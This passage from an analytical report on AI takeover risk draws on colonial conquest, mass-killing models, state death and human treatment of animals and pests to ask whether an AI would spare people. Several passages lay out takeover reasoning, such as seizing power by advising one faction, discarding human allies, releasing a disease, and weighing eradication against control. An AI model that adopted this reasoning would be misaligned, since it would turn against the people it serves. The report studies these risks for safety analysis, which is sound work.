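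One group of colonists, the sealers on the islands of Bass Strait north of Tasmania, did want Aboriginal labour. They took Aboriginal women, often by force, and relied on the women's skill at hunting seals and seabirds. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from these women, who were more likely to leave descendants than the people the government had taken into its care.

### Spanish America

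Spain's colonists wanted workers from the start, to dig for gold and silver and to grow food. The Crown wanted tribute and a share of the metal, and it had promised the Pope to convert the inhabitants. Everyone in power therefore had some reason to keep the population alive, which makes Spanish America a much better test of Olson's argument than Tasmania.

Spanish colonists got labour through the *encomienda*, a grant that entitled its holder to work or tribute from particular Native communities. In return, the holder was supposed to protect them and teach them Christianity. To curb abuses, the Crown issued the Laws of Burgos (1512), which required food and rest periods for workers. The New Laws (1542) banned the enslavement of Native people and barred colonists from passing their grants to their heirs.

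The population collapsed all the same. All the early figures are uncertain, especially those from before the conquest.

| Place | What colonists mainly wanted | Earlier population | Later population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | Land | 3,000–15,000 (1803) | A few hundred (1835) |
| Hispaniola | Labour | About 60,000 (1508) | About 26,000 (1514) |
| Central Mexico | Labour and tribute | 5–25 million (1519) | About 1 million (around 1620) |

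Disease was the main cause of the population collapse in Mexico. Smallpox arrived in 1520, and great epidemics followed in the 1540s and 1570s. No ruler of the time could have stopped them, however much he valued his subjects, so the collapse is weak evidence that the Crown's interest in its subjects did nothing to protect them.

Hispaniola, the Caribbean island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is a harder case for Olson. Officials counted about 60,000 Native people in 1508, after many had already died, and about 26,000 in 1514. The first recorded smallpox epidemic did not reach the island until the end of 1518. Other infections may have come earlier, and some people fled and were not counted. But the early decline points to overwork, hunger and violence in the gold fields, under masters who needed the workers.

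One reason is that colonists who held grants had shorter time horizons than the Crown. They could lose a grant to a rival at the next redistribution, and they often hoped to go home rich within a few years. Like Olson's insecure rulers, they therefore gained by taking what they could at once, even though the Crown lost by it.

The workers were also replaceable. As the people of Hispaniola died, colonists raided the Bahamas for replacements, nearly emptying those islands, and imported a growing number of enslaved Africans. A stronger party that needs labour may still let individual workers die if replacing them costs less than keeping them alive.

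The Crown could have corrected both problems if it had been able to enforce its laws. When a new viceroy tried to apply the New Laws in Peru, the colonists rebelled and killed him in 1546. By then the Crown had already withdrawn the ban on inheriting grants. Officials an ocean away depended on the colonists to hold the country, which limited how severely they could punish them.

Even accurate information reached the Crown late. Officials set tribute for a whole community and recounted its people only occasionally, so when many people died, each surviving household owed more just when it was least able to pay. If 1,000 households owed one unit each and half of them died, the survivors owed two units each until the next count.

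The Crown did not always put its subjects first, even when it had the power to. From 1573, its viceroy in Peru made communities send about one in seven of their adult men each year to the silver mines at Potosí and elsewhere. The work was deadly and many people fled the provinces that had to supply it, but the system lasted until 1812. The Crown was a patient ruler, but it kept the system going because the silver was worth more to it than the tribute and lives it lost.

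Native populations in Mexico and Peru eventually recovered and now number in the millions, while Tasmania's nearly disappeared. Their starting sizes explain much of the difference, so it cannot all be credited to the Spanish need for labour. A population of 10 million that shrinks by 95% still has half a million people. The same decline leaves only 300 people from a population of 6,000, few enough for a single island settlement to hold and a few bad winters to kill. Humanity, with eight billion people, would be hard to wipe out with sixteenth-century methods.

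An AI that ruled through copies of itself might avoid the conflict between the Crown and its colonists, since the copies would share its time horizon. It might also keep accurate counts. It would then resemble Olson's ruler more closely than any human empire did, and would treat people only as well as their output justified.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as models for AI

Writers on AI have used these conquests mainly to argue about whether a small force can take over a much larger society. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the best-known essay of this kind, which discusses three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around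 the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' technology was better than their enemies', but not by much. He attributes the rest of their success to strategy and diplomacy, and guesses that they learned these skills from experience. They divided their opponents, recruited allies and judged well when they could safely break their word. An AI might likewise take over without vastly superior technology, perhaps by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another and ending up as the real ruler.

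Several readers objected that disease was responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso won without it, and that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and struck his allies as well as his enemies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reported that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. The point about Afonso is a good one, but in Peru an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, so Pizarro's victory is weaker evidence of what a small force can do to a stable state.

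Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, saying that the conquistadors had few failed attempts. Some attempts did fail, however. Only four of the about 300 men whom Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528 survived, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept the Spanish out of most of their territory for more than two centuries. Small forces won major victories where they could capture an existing centre of power, but did much worse against scattered peoples who had no emperor to take hostage.

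Kokotajlo's essay is about how conquerors win, but its cases also bear on what they do afterwards. At the final siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 Native allies. A conqueror who depends this much on local allies can't kill everyone. Once the Spanish needed these allies less, they broke their treaties with them and ruled the whole region, which is another example of the commitment problem. Afonso wanted to control trade, which required only ports, so he left the inland empires in place.

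An AI might need human allies for a while, as Cortés needed Native allies. But the gap between Spaniards and Aztecs was tiny compared with the one MIRI imagines, and both sides were human. The Spanish ate food that Native farmers grew, married into Native families and ruled through Native officials. Native peoples could also learn from the colonizers, as the Mapuche and the Plains tribes did when they took up horses and became far more dangerous enemies. Humans might borrow an AI's tools, but they couldn't learn to think at its speed, so the gap might keep widening, whereas colonial gaps sometimes narrowed.

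Disease makes the colonial record harder to use as evidence about incentives. In the Americas, it killed much of the native population, and settlers then took the land. In much of tropical Africa, where disease killed Europeans instead, they settled in small numbers and mostly ruled the existing population. Whether colonists replaced people or ruled them therefore depended partly on diseases that nobody had chosen to spread. An AI, by contrast, would be immune to human diseases and could release one deliberately.

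The conquerors also had critics at home. The priest Bartolomé de Las Casas arrived in the Caribbean in 1502 and accompanied the conquistador Diego Velázquez. Winter recounts in *Conquest* that Las Casas's *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*, written in 1542, described the massacres in Cuba, Mexico and Peru. His campaign helped bring about the New Laws that same year. The laws fell well short of what he wanted, but they freed some slaves and limited what colonists could demand. People conquered by an AI that cared nothing for them would have no defender like Las Casas on the other side, but they would also be spared the revenge and contempt that drove some of the killing on colonial frontiers.

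## Mass killings and small states since 1945

The record since 1945 is better evidence about incentives than the colonial record, because disease caused so many of the colonial deaths. Since 1945, governments have deliberately killed millions of civilians under their own rule, which suggests that a weak group can be in great danger. Yet conquerors have eliminated hardly any recognised states, even those much weaker than their neighbours.

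### Killing for a larger share of the oil money

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) ask when a government would gain by killing part of its own population. In their model, two groups first decide whether to fight for control of the state, and how hard. The winner can then kill members of the other group or drive them out. The losers can claim a share of the state's income that depends on their numbers, so the winner keeps a larger share if there are fewer of them, but it loses what the dead would have produced.

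A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A country has 10 million people, 6 million in the winning group and 4 million in the losing one. Oil brings in $10 billion a year, which the state divides equally among everyone. Each person also produces $3,000 a year, and 20% of what the losers produce goes to the winners as tax. If the winners kill 2 million of the losers, their share of the oil money rises from 60% to 75%, a gain of $1.5 billion a year. They lose $1.2 billion a year in tax, so their net gain is $300 million a year.

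| Case | Oil money gained | Tax lost | Does killing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Oil brings in only $5 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Each person produces $6,000 | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion | No |
| Losers can claim only half a share each | $0.75 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| The smaller group wins | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
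| The groups are equal in size | $1.25 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes, for either group |

The general condition is short. Let *N* be the whole population, *W* the number of winners, *k* the number of people they kill, *R* the oil money, *y* one person's output and *t* the fraction of it that the winners collect. Let *m* run from 0, if the losers can claim nothing, to 1, if they can claim a full share each. Killing *k* people raises the winners' oil income by *mRkW*/(*N*(*N* − *k*)) and loses them *tyk* in tax. Dividing both by *k*, killing pays if

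*mRW*/(*N*(*N* − *k*)) > *ty*

In the first row of the table, the left side is $750 for each person killed and the right side is $600. Larger resource rents raise the left side, and more productive workers raise the right side. The paper's main prediction is therefore that mass killing is more likely where rents are large and labour is unproductive. The left side also grows with *k*, because fewer people are left to share the same oil. In this version, winners who gain by killing some of the losers gain even more by killing the rest.

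The fourth row implies that outsiders may make killing more likely when they force a government to share more fairly with a minority. Each member of the minority then costs the government more, and a government that can no longer keep the money by discriminating may kill instead.

Both groups foresee the winner's choice while they are still fighting. In the first draft of the paper, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) find that when only the larger group would kill, the smaller one fights harder to compensate. When the groups are similar in size and either would kill, both fight harder.

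### What the killings since 1945 show

By the draft's count, about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War have killed between 12 and 25 million civilians. Governments carried out almost all of these episodes. Mass killings occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, but in none of 23 wars between states. If wars between states had carried the same risk, the chance of finding no mass killings in 23 wars would have been about one in ten thousand.

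Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to the state budget. After a civil war, winners and losers still share one budget, so the size of each group matters. Two countries have no common budget, so killing foreigners doesn't increase anyone's share. But this explanation needs an exception for conquerors who want to keep the land. In the Second World War, Germany killed millions of civilians in Poland and the Soviet Union, partly to make room for German settlers. Wars between states may have involved so little mass killing since 1960 because few attackers were trying to annex and settle territory.

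The 2015 paper tests the model on countries and ethnic groups. Both analyses support the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds, along with other parts of the theory. The group data are useful because they allow comparisons between groups living under the same government. In the draft's own tests, autocracy stopped predicting mass killing once the analysis accounted for killing's tendency to persist from year to year and for unmeasured differences between countries.

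The evidence on productivity is less consistent. The draft cites earlier research that found larger refugee flows from countries where farm workers produce little, as the model predicts. But in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat find that mass killings between 1820 and 1998 were more likely at intermediate incomes than in the poorest countries. The poorest governments may be unable to organise killing on that scale. If so, low productivity could still be a motive, but its effect would be hard to see in the poorest countries.

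The usual definition also leaves out small groups, because a massacre counts as a mass killing only if at least 50,000 civilians die. Tasmania's Aboriginal population was at most 15,000 when the British arrived, so killing all of them wouldn't have qualified. The data are therefore of little use for studying the smallest groups, which are the easiest to destroy.

Sudan's Darfur region is an example of the conditions occurring together. Government-backed militias began killing people there in 2003, while Sudan was becoming an important oil producer and after peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Labour productivity was low, and other countries were slow to intervene. Estimates of the death toll range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to leave their homes. Esteban and colleagues chose Darfur as an illustration,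 so it isn't an independent test.

### When human work adds almost nothing

If people's work were worth nothing to the party in power, the right side of the condition would be zero, and the party would gain from killing whenever the victims could claim any rent. Mohseni's independence close to 1 describes such a case. Applying the model to it means extrapolating far beyond the data, in which every government was human, needed soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and ruled people who produced something.

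The left side may not carry over to AI either. It depends on *m*, each living person's claim on the stronger party's income. A government may have to respect such claims because foreign donors watch its budget more closely than its police. An AI strong enough to kill people with impunity could usually stop paying them instead, which would reduce *m* to zero, so killing them would not increase its share.

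The motive would return if something forced AIs to pay but didn't stop them from killing. Suppose a law gives every living person $10,000 a year from AI profits, and the AIs that inherit the law keep to its wording. Each death then saves them $10,000 a year. If the law instead divided a fixed total among whoever is alive, the AIs would save nothing by killing some people, but they would still save the full amount by killing everyone. Human groups would also have a reason to kill each other, as in the original model.

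Even if people had no legal claim to resources, they would still use food, land and energy, so an AI that wanted those resources for something else would gain a little from each death. The evidence on mass killings is relevant to AI mainly for this reason. It suggests that human rulers sometimes kill people who use more than they produce, but it can't show how much an AI would lose from people's use of resources or gain from what they produce.

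The simple condition also omits punishment. Studies reviewed in the 2010 draft suggest that outside intervention aimed directly at the killers can stop or slow them. Small states have had much more reliable protection of this kind than minorities have.

### How often states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now, so the same rate of state death today would mean losing about one state a year.

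Fazal (2004) writes in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945". A later article by Fazal lists a few exceptions and near misses. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990. Fazal also counts some occupations that moved no borders, including those that followed the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

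The change may be due to luck. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* discusses the argument that enormous wars are so rare that several decades without one prove little. This is a serious objection to claims that war in general has declined, but a weaker one to Fazal's figures. If the number of states since 1945 has averaged two thirds of today's, the old rate would have produced about 50 state deaths by 2022. Only a handful occurred, which is too few to attribute to chance alone unless most state deaths cluster in great wars. Some did, so the absence of a third world war probably explains part of the difference.

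A state's people usually survive its death, so in this report's terms state death is a form of disempowerment. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it became independent again more than a century later. A low rate of state death shows that strong states have mostly stopped annexing weak ones, but not that they have stopped controlling them. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and each installed a friendly government without claiming the country's territory.

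Fazal also counts only states that other states recognised. The political scientist Gleditsch notes that a book by Douglas Lemke adds groups that held territory without recognition, such as Somaliland, with data going back to 1810. Humans living alongside AIs might resemble either recognised states or these unrecognised groups, depending on whether the AIs accepted human governments as members of the same system.

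### Why conquest became rare

Fazal's 2004 study estimates how a state's characteristics affect its risk of dying, taking power and alliances into account. It finds only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This is encouraging for the weak, since weakness alone didn't doom a state. But no state in the sample was as far ahead of its neighbours as a superintelligence would be of humanity, and all of them relied on human armies, which needed food and sleep.

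Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely than other states to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will grow stronger by taking the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This is the commitment problem again, but here the victim isn't a party to the dispute. Japan annexed Korea in the early twentieth century after wars with China and Russia over the peninsula. Humans would be in a similar position if they owned power stations and chip factories that two rival AIs could use, because each AI might seize these facilities to keep them from the other.

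Yet rivalry between great powers may also have protected small states after 1945. Nuclear weapons gave the United States and the Soviet Union a strong reason to avoid fighting each other, and both found it safer to replace another country's government than to redraw its borders. Rivalry between AIs would protect people in this way only if a war between the AIs would be ruinous for both sides and taking human property risked starting one.

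Fazal finds that trade alone didn't protect weak countries from the colonial empires of the 1700s and 1800s, though it might give a stronger country less reason to invade, for example by letting it buy oil instead of seizing it. Countries in Africa and Asia whose only ties to Britain or France were commercial treaties lost their independence more often than those in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed both. The embassies may not have protected anyone, since an empire was unlikely to open one in a country it already planned to take. Trade would protect people living alongside AIs even less, because it would work only while they supplied something.

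Conquered countries are also hard to hold. Fazal writes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims, and that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state will come back. Invaders often misjudge how much resistance they will meet, as Russia did in Ukraine. The protection that resistance gives depends on occupiers being few and getting tired, and on their governments losing patience. An AI that could put several guards on every person would have none of these weaknesses. Resistance would still matter against an AI that had just taken over and was short of power and machines.

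Fazal gives most of the credit to a norm against territorial conquest, a shared standard that states don't take each other's land by force. The UN Charter made it law in 1945. Some states follow it because they want no more land, others because they value stability or fear punishment. In *State Death*, the book that develops this research, Fazal credits the United States with imposing the norm on others. The 2022 article adds that the United States could easily support the norm because it had already finished its own westward expansion. A group of AIs that had divided up most of the world's resources might likewise want a rule against further seizures, and the rule might cover what humans still owned.

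These explanations are hard to separate because nuclear weapons, two superpowers, freer trade and the Charter arrived within a few years of each other. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States (2025)* treats the claim that the norm caused the drop as still to be tested. Kuwait is the most informative case. Iraq wanted oil, which a conqueror can seize far more easily than a modern economy's skills, so trade gave Kuwait little protection. Iraq occupied the whole country within days, and Kuwait's resistance couldn't have driven it out, but a coalition led by the United States did. This supports the view that small states' survival depends on a strong enforcer, although the coalition also wanted to keep Kuwait's oil out of Iraqi hands.

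The norm has never covered what governments do at home. Many of the roughly 50 mass killings took place inside borders that other states respected. Law among AIs might likewise fail to protect humans if the AIs treated humanity as a minority within their own territory rather than as a neighbouring state. AIs that ran the power grid, the factories and the police in every country would resemble a government much more than a neighbour.

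### Whether the norm is weakening

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. In an E-International Relations interview after the seizure, Fazal called Ukraine a buffer state in some respects and said Russia was "chipping away" at the norm. The 2022 article argues that the West's weak response probably encouraged Russia to attempt much more.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to take an entire recognised country since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Other states imposed heavy sanctions on Russia and sent weapons to Ukraine, but they did not send armies as they had for Kuwait. Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. Fazal accepts that defending the norm against conquest isn't worth a third world war.

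Later writing is gloomier. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) says the norm against conquest, a pillar of the postwar order, is crumbling. It predicts that other powers will be more tempted by conquest if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially with international recognition. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warned against pushing Ukraine into a lopsided peace. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *The Price of Peace in Ukraine* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs* had argued by February 2026 that Ukraine could no longer hope to recover all its territory and that a settlement should accept Russia's actual control of the land it occupies.

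One war, even a large one, is not enough evidence that the old rate of state death is returning. Russia has not erased Ukraine, and Russia's losses may deter others. But Fazal notes that states trying to annex land often attack civilians indiscriminately, to crush resistance or even to empty an area of people. If conquest became common again, wars between states might start to resemble the civil wars, a third of which involved mass killing.

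The contrast between Kuwait and Ukraine is the most useful part of this record for the AI case. Other states reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait because they could defeat Iraq with losses and risks they were willing to accept. They stopped short of doing the same for Ukraine because they couldn't defeat Russia on those terms. Among several AIs of similar strength, a coalition might protect people as one protected Kuwait, if its members saw a seizure of human property as a threat to themselves. If one AI were stronger than all the others together, humans would have no such coalition to protect them.

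## Animals, pests and symbionts

Humans live alongside millions of far weaker species, even though animals can't sign treaties or call on allies as states can. People who expect AI to tolerate humanity often cite bees or pets, while those who don't tend to cite ants or horses. Whether a comparison applies to AI depends on what keeps the weaker species alive and whether it would also protect people.

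### Bees, wolves and monkeys

Humans are far more capable than honeybees and could wipe them out, but both species gain from coexistence. Bees pollinate crops that farmers would otherwise have to pollinate by hand or by machine, so farmers pay beekeepers to bring hives to their fields.

Bees are protected only as far as farmers need them. US beekeepers lose roughly 40% of their colonies in a typical year and replace them by splitting the surviving hives, so the population lasts. Wild bees, which nobody rents out, have done worse. The rusty patched bumblebee, once common in the eastern United States, has vanished from most of its former range. A cheap pollinating robot would give farmers less reason to keep honeybees.

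The capability gap is much smaller between Ethiopian wolves and geladas, monkeys closely related to baboons. The wolves walk through gelada herds and hardly ever attack the young, which would be easy prey. Observers found that wolves caught rodents in about two thirds of their attempts among geladas, but in only a quarter away from them. In one recorded attack, geladas forced a wolf to drop an infant, then chased the wolf off and kept it from coming back.

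The wolves behave like Thompson's patient bandits. A wolf that spares a young gelada gives up one meal but keeps access to better hunting, which the geladas can take away. An AI would have the same reason for restraint only if people could still help it or shut it out.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues that ants could do a lot of useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carrying glue into cracks or keeping other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor for $5 a day, the price of about nine minutes of a human cleaner's time.

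People can't hire ants because there is no way to tell an ant what the job is or what it would get in return. An ant may also be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. AI and people can communicate, so they wouldn't face the same communication barrier. They also wouldn't need to share many concepts to make a deal. Even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful offer to make to ants, because a creature with no skills can still save a stronger one some trouble by moving out of the way.

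Grace concedes that people could eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may come to do everything people do. But AI might become very powerful long before then, and people could have niche uses in the meantime.

Moving out of the way is also a weaker form of trade than it sounds, because all the ants get in return is not being killed, and they need somewhere else to go. People could clear a particular site for an AI's solar panels, but they couldn't clear the Earth. Language would let people negotiate with the AI, but it wouldn't give them anything to offer.

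### Horses after the tractor

US farmers replaced horses when tractors did the same work better, even though horses could follow commands. The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The number of horses off farms fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The animal numbers for 1920 to 1950 in the table come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a US government report, and the rest come from Olmstead and Rhode.

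| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, US farmers used about 93 million acres to feed horses and mules. But horses lost their value as workers, and the land that fed them had a better use. By 1960, farmers used only 5 million acres this way and grew food and fibre for people on much of the rest.

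Tractors took decades to replace horses. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the spread of tractors lowered the prices of horses and their feed, which helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between the two. A similar fall in wages could keep people employed alongside AI for a while. But a horse has to be fed even if it costs nothing to buy, and cheaper feed didn't stop farms from replacing most of their horses.

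Some niche uses for horses and mules lasted, as Grace expects some will for people. Many small cotton and tobacco farmers in the South couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment. But Csorba reports that by 1956, about two thirds of the farms that used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year.

The herd shrank by about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, slowly enough for farmers to manage mostly by breeding fewer animals. Between 1950 and 1958, it shrank by about 10% a year. The number slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled 6% of that year's decline in 1940 and 49% in 1956. Humanity is less exposed to a decline through reduced breeding, because people decide for themselves whether to have children. To cause one, an AI would have to take away their livelihoods or their control over births.

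The number of horses in the United States later recovered somewhat, to 5.3 million in 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. Soares concludes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that outlasted their economic use survived because people like horses. For humans, the equivalent would be an AI that cares at least slightly about them.

### Survival on the stronger partner's terms

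Domestic animals have often outnumbered their wild relatives. Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, died out in 1627, while there are about 1.5 billion cattle today. But farmers decide what cattle eat, which ones breed and when they die. Soares adds that people keep cows partly because they can't yet make anything more useful out of the same matter, and that the cow population might collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

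How well a domesticated animal lives depends on what its owner wants from it. A pet cat whose owner likes it gets regular meals and medical care, and usually lives longer than a stray. A chicken bred for meat typically dies at about six weeks old. People might likewise live better under an AI's care than they ever managed alone, or they might be treated more like the chicken. In either case they would be disempowered, because the AI would set the terms.

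Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, are an extreme case of dependence. They descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Nearly all animals, plants and fungi still need them. But human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, can't live outside the cell, and depend on proteins made from genes in the cell's nucleus. The cell also breaks down damaged or surplus mitochondria.

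At least one group of organisms, the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*, has lost its mitochondria altogether. It lives in animal guts, where there is little oxygen. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* describes how researchers sequenced its genome and found none of the proteins that mitochondria use. Related organisms had kept at least a shrunken remnant of theirs.

In other species, such remnants still assemble clusters of iron and sulphur, which many proteins need. *Monocercomonoides* assembles them with genes that came from bacteria. Its close relative *Paratrimastix pyriformis* has both the bacterial genes and a remnant organelle, so *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* concludes that the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* probably acquired the genes before losing the mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*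 reports the same complete loss in all three species studied from the group, and dates it to about 100 million years ago.

This order fits Mohseni's result that an AI that doesn't care about humans has no reason to leave them anything once it is fully independent. *Paratrimastix* shows that a partner can also survive after something else takes over one of its functions, perhaps because it still has others. Complete loss is extremely rare, but this is weak reassurance because *Monocercomonoides* needed a lucky transfer of genes, whereas companies are trying to replace human work on purpose.

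### An invader in the human niche

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that different species often cooperate, and that a predator depends on its prey for survival. They think an invasive species is a better comparison for AI, because predator and prey occupy different niches, while developers design AI to do what humans do. When an invader has large advantages, the native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives.

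Predators usually go hungry before they can catch the last of their prey, so some prey survive even though the predators don't hold back. This protection disappears if the predators find something else to eat. Cats and a native parakeet lived together for decades on Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand. Sealers released rabbits there in 1879, and the rabbits fed a larger population of cats. The parakeet was extinct by about 1891. The cats were no stronger or more skilled than before, but they no longer ran short of food when parakeets became scarce.

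An AI would only partly occupy the human niche. It would compete with people for jobs, energy and land, but it wouldn't eat their food, and it could operate in deserts or in space. Introduced species that compete with native ones have caused far fewer known extinctions than introduced predators have. The comparison therefore supports the view that AI would push people aside more than the view that it would kill them all. Bengio and colleagues also point out that humans are unintentionally driving many species extinct, mostly by taking over their habitat. AI could endanger people in the same way if it wanted the places where they live, even if it had no use for their food.

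### Eradicating a pest or controlling it

Swimmers avoid jellyfish because leaving the water is easier than clearing the sea of them. When avoiding a pest isn't enough, people can control it every year or eradicate it. Eradication ends the recurring cost of control as long as the pest can't return.

Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for eradication. By common estimates, the disease and the vaccinations against it cost the world more than $1 billion a year in the late 1960s. The global eradication campaign that began in 1967 cost about $300 million, less than smallpox cost the world every four months. At the 5% discount rate used earlier, ending those costs permanently was worth $20 billion, nearly 70 times the cost of the campaign.

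The smallpox virus had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to recognise. Finding the last ones still took more than 100,000 health workers going from house to house in India alone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus now survives only in samples that two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, keep for research.

Between 2001 and 2006, hunters removed more than 79,000 feral goats from Santiago Island in the Galápagos, where the animals were destroying native vegetation. The campaign cost about $6.1 million. Hunters shot most of the goats at an average cost of about $50 each, but the last 1,000 cost $2 million, or $2,000 each. To find them, the hunters used helicopters and released radio-collared goats, which sought out other goats and revealed where they were hiding.

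Killing the last goats was worth the money because a few survivors could have restored the population. A goat herd can double in about two years, so 1,000 goats could have returned to the original number in about 13 years. People breed much more slowly, and even if 1,000 survivors doubled every 25 years, they would need almost 600 years to reach eight billion. An AI that treated a large human population as a threat could therefore leave the last survivors alone for centuries, provided it kept them from rebuilding advanced technology.

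Greater capability can make either eradication or control more attractive. In an invented example, eradicating a pest at first costs 100, including 60 to find the last survivors. Control costs 2 a year, and the remaining pests do damage worth 1 a year.

| What changes | Control and damage for ever, at 5% | Eradication | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | Control |
| Finding the last survivors costs a tenth as much | 60 | 46 | Eradication |
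| Control and all of eradication cost a tenth as much | 24 | 10 | Eradication |
| The damage also falls to a tenth | 6 | 10 | Control |

Better search methods favour eradication over control because only eradication requires finding the last survivors. Better protection against damage, such as a fence or a vaccine, favours control. Helicopters gave people the means to eradicate goats, and better needles gave them the means to eradicate smallpox, but people would not have eradicated either if it had done no harm.

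An AI might have more trouble eradicating people than goats, because people can plan and fight back. However, it might locate people more easily, by their phones, lights and fires.

### A simulated ecology of humans and AI

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) turns the comparison with ecology into a mathematical model in which human wellbeing, AI development, the strength of governance and the level of conflict change over time and affect one another. In the model, humans and AI each supply things the other needs, while governance limits conflict and runaway AI growth.

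In the general version, a list of variables *x* changes at the rate

*b* − *Ax* − *νx*³

Here *b* is outside support, and *A* combines self-limitation, governance and conflict, minus mutual benefit. The equation's last term prevents unlimited growth. Chakraborty proves that if the forces that dampen change are stronger than the mutual benefit, the system has a single equilibrium and always moves towards it.

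The proof is less encouraging than it sounds, because the paper counts any resting point as a "coexistence equilibrium", and people could be badly off at one. The proof's condition also doesn't hold in the simulations. They reach several different outcomes depending on where they start, whereas a system that met the condition would settle at the same resting point from any start.

The main simulation starts from 1,225 combinations of AI development and governance levels. Of these, 52.5% end in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination, and 7.0% in a persistent state that brings little benefit. The initial level of AI development affects the outcome most. Low to moderate levels lead to coexistence across most levels of governance, and higher levels lead to domination.

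A second set of runs varies how governance works.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance scores badly partly because the coexistence index counts AI development as well as human wellbeing, so someone who cares only about people might judge that outcome differently. Increasing the benefit that AI gets from the relationship helps only up to a point, after which AI gains too much relative to people and domination becomes more likely.

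A grid with more high values of initial AI development would have given a figure lower than 52.5%, so that figure is not the probability that humans and AI will coexist. Chakraborty describes the simulations as consistency and stress tests, not measurements of real societies, and notes that the model leaves out hidden information and more complex strategy. The model also assumes that AI will continue to depend on human data, energy and maintenance, so it can show how an unbalanced partnership might turn into domination but not whether that dependence will last.

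### What people can do that animals can't

Humans ignore plankton and countless other species, but a count of today's relationships makes coexistence look more common than it has been, because it leaves out extinct species. By one estimate, wild species make up about 4% of the weight of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up nearly all the rest. Wild mammals declined largely because people wanted the land they lived on. An AI that needed the land and energy people use would be more like a farmer clearing a forest than a person ignoring plankton.

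The animal cases show that extreme weakness alone doesn't doom a species, and that usefulness protects a species only while the stronger one has no better substitute. They can't show how often an AI would spare people, because humans made the choice in nearly all of them, and humans often feel sympathy for animals. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would feel anything similar.

Horses did not create the farmers who replaced them with tractors, but people build AI, so for now they can influence its goals or refuse to build it. This ability could also give a misaligned AI a reason to remove people that humans don't have for removing goats, because people could build another AI that competes with it.

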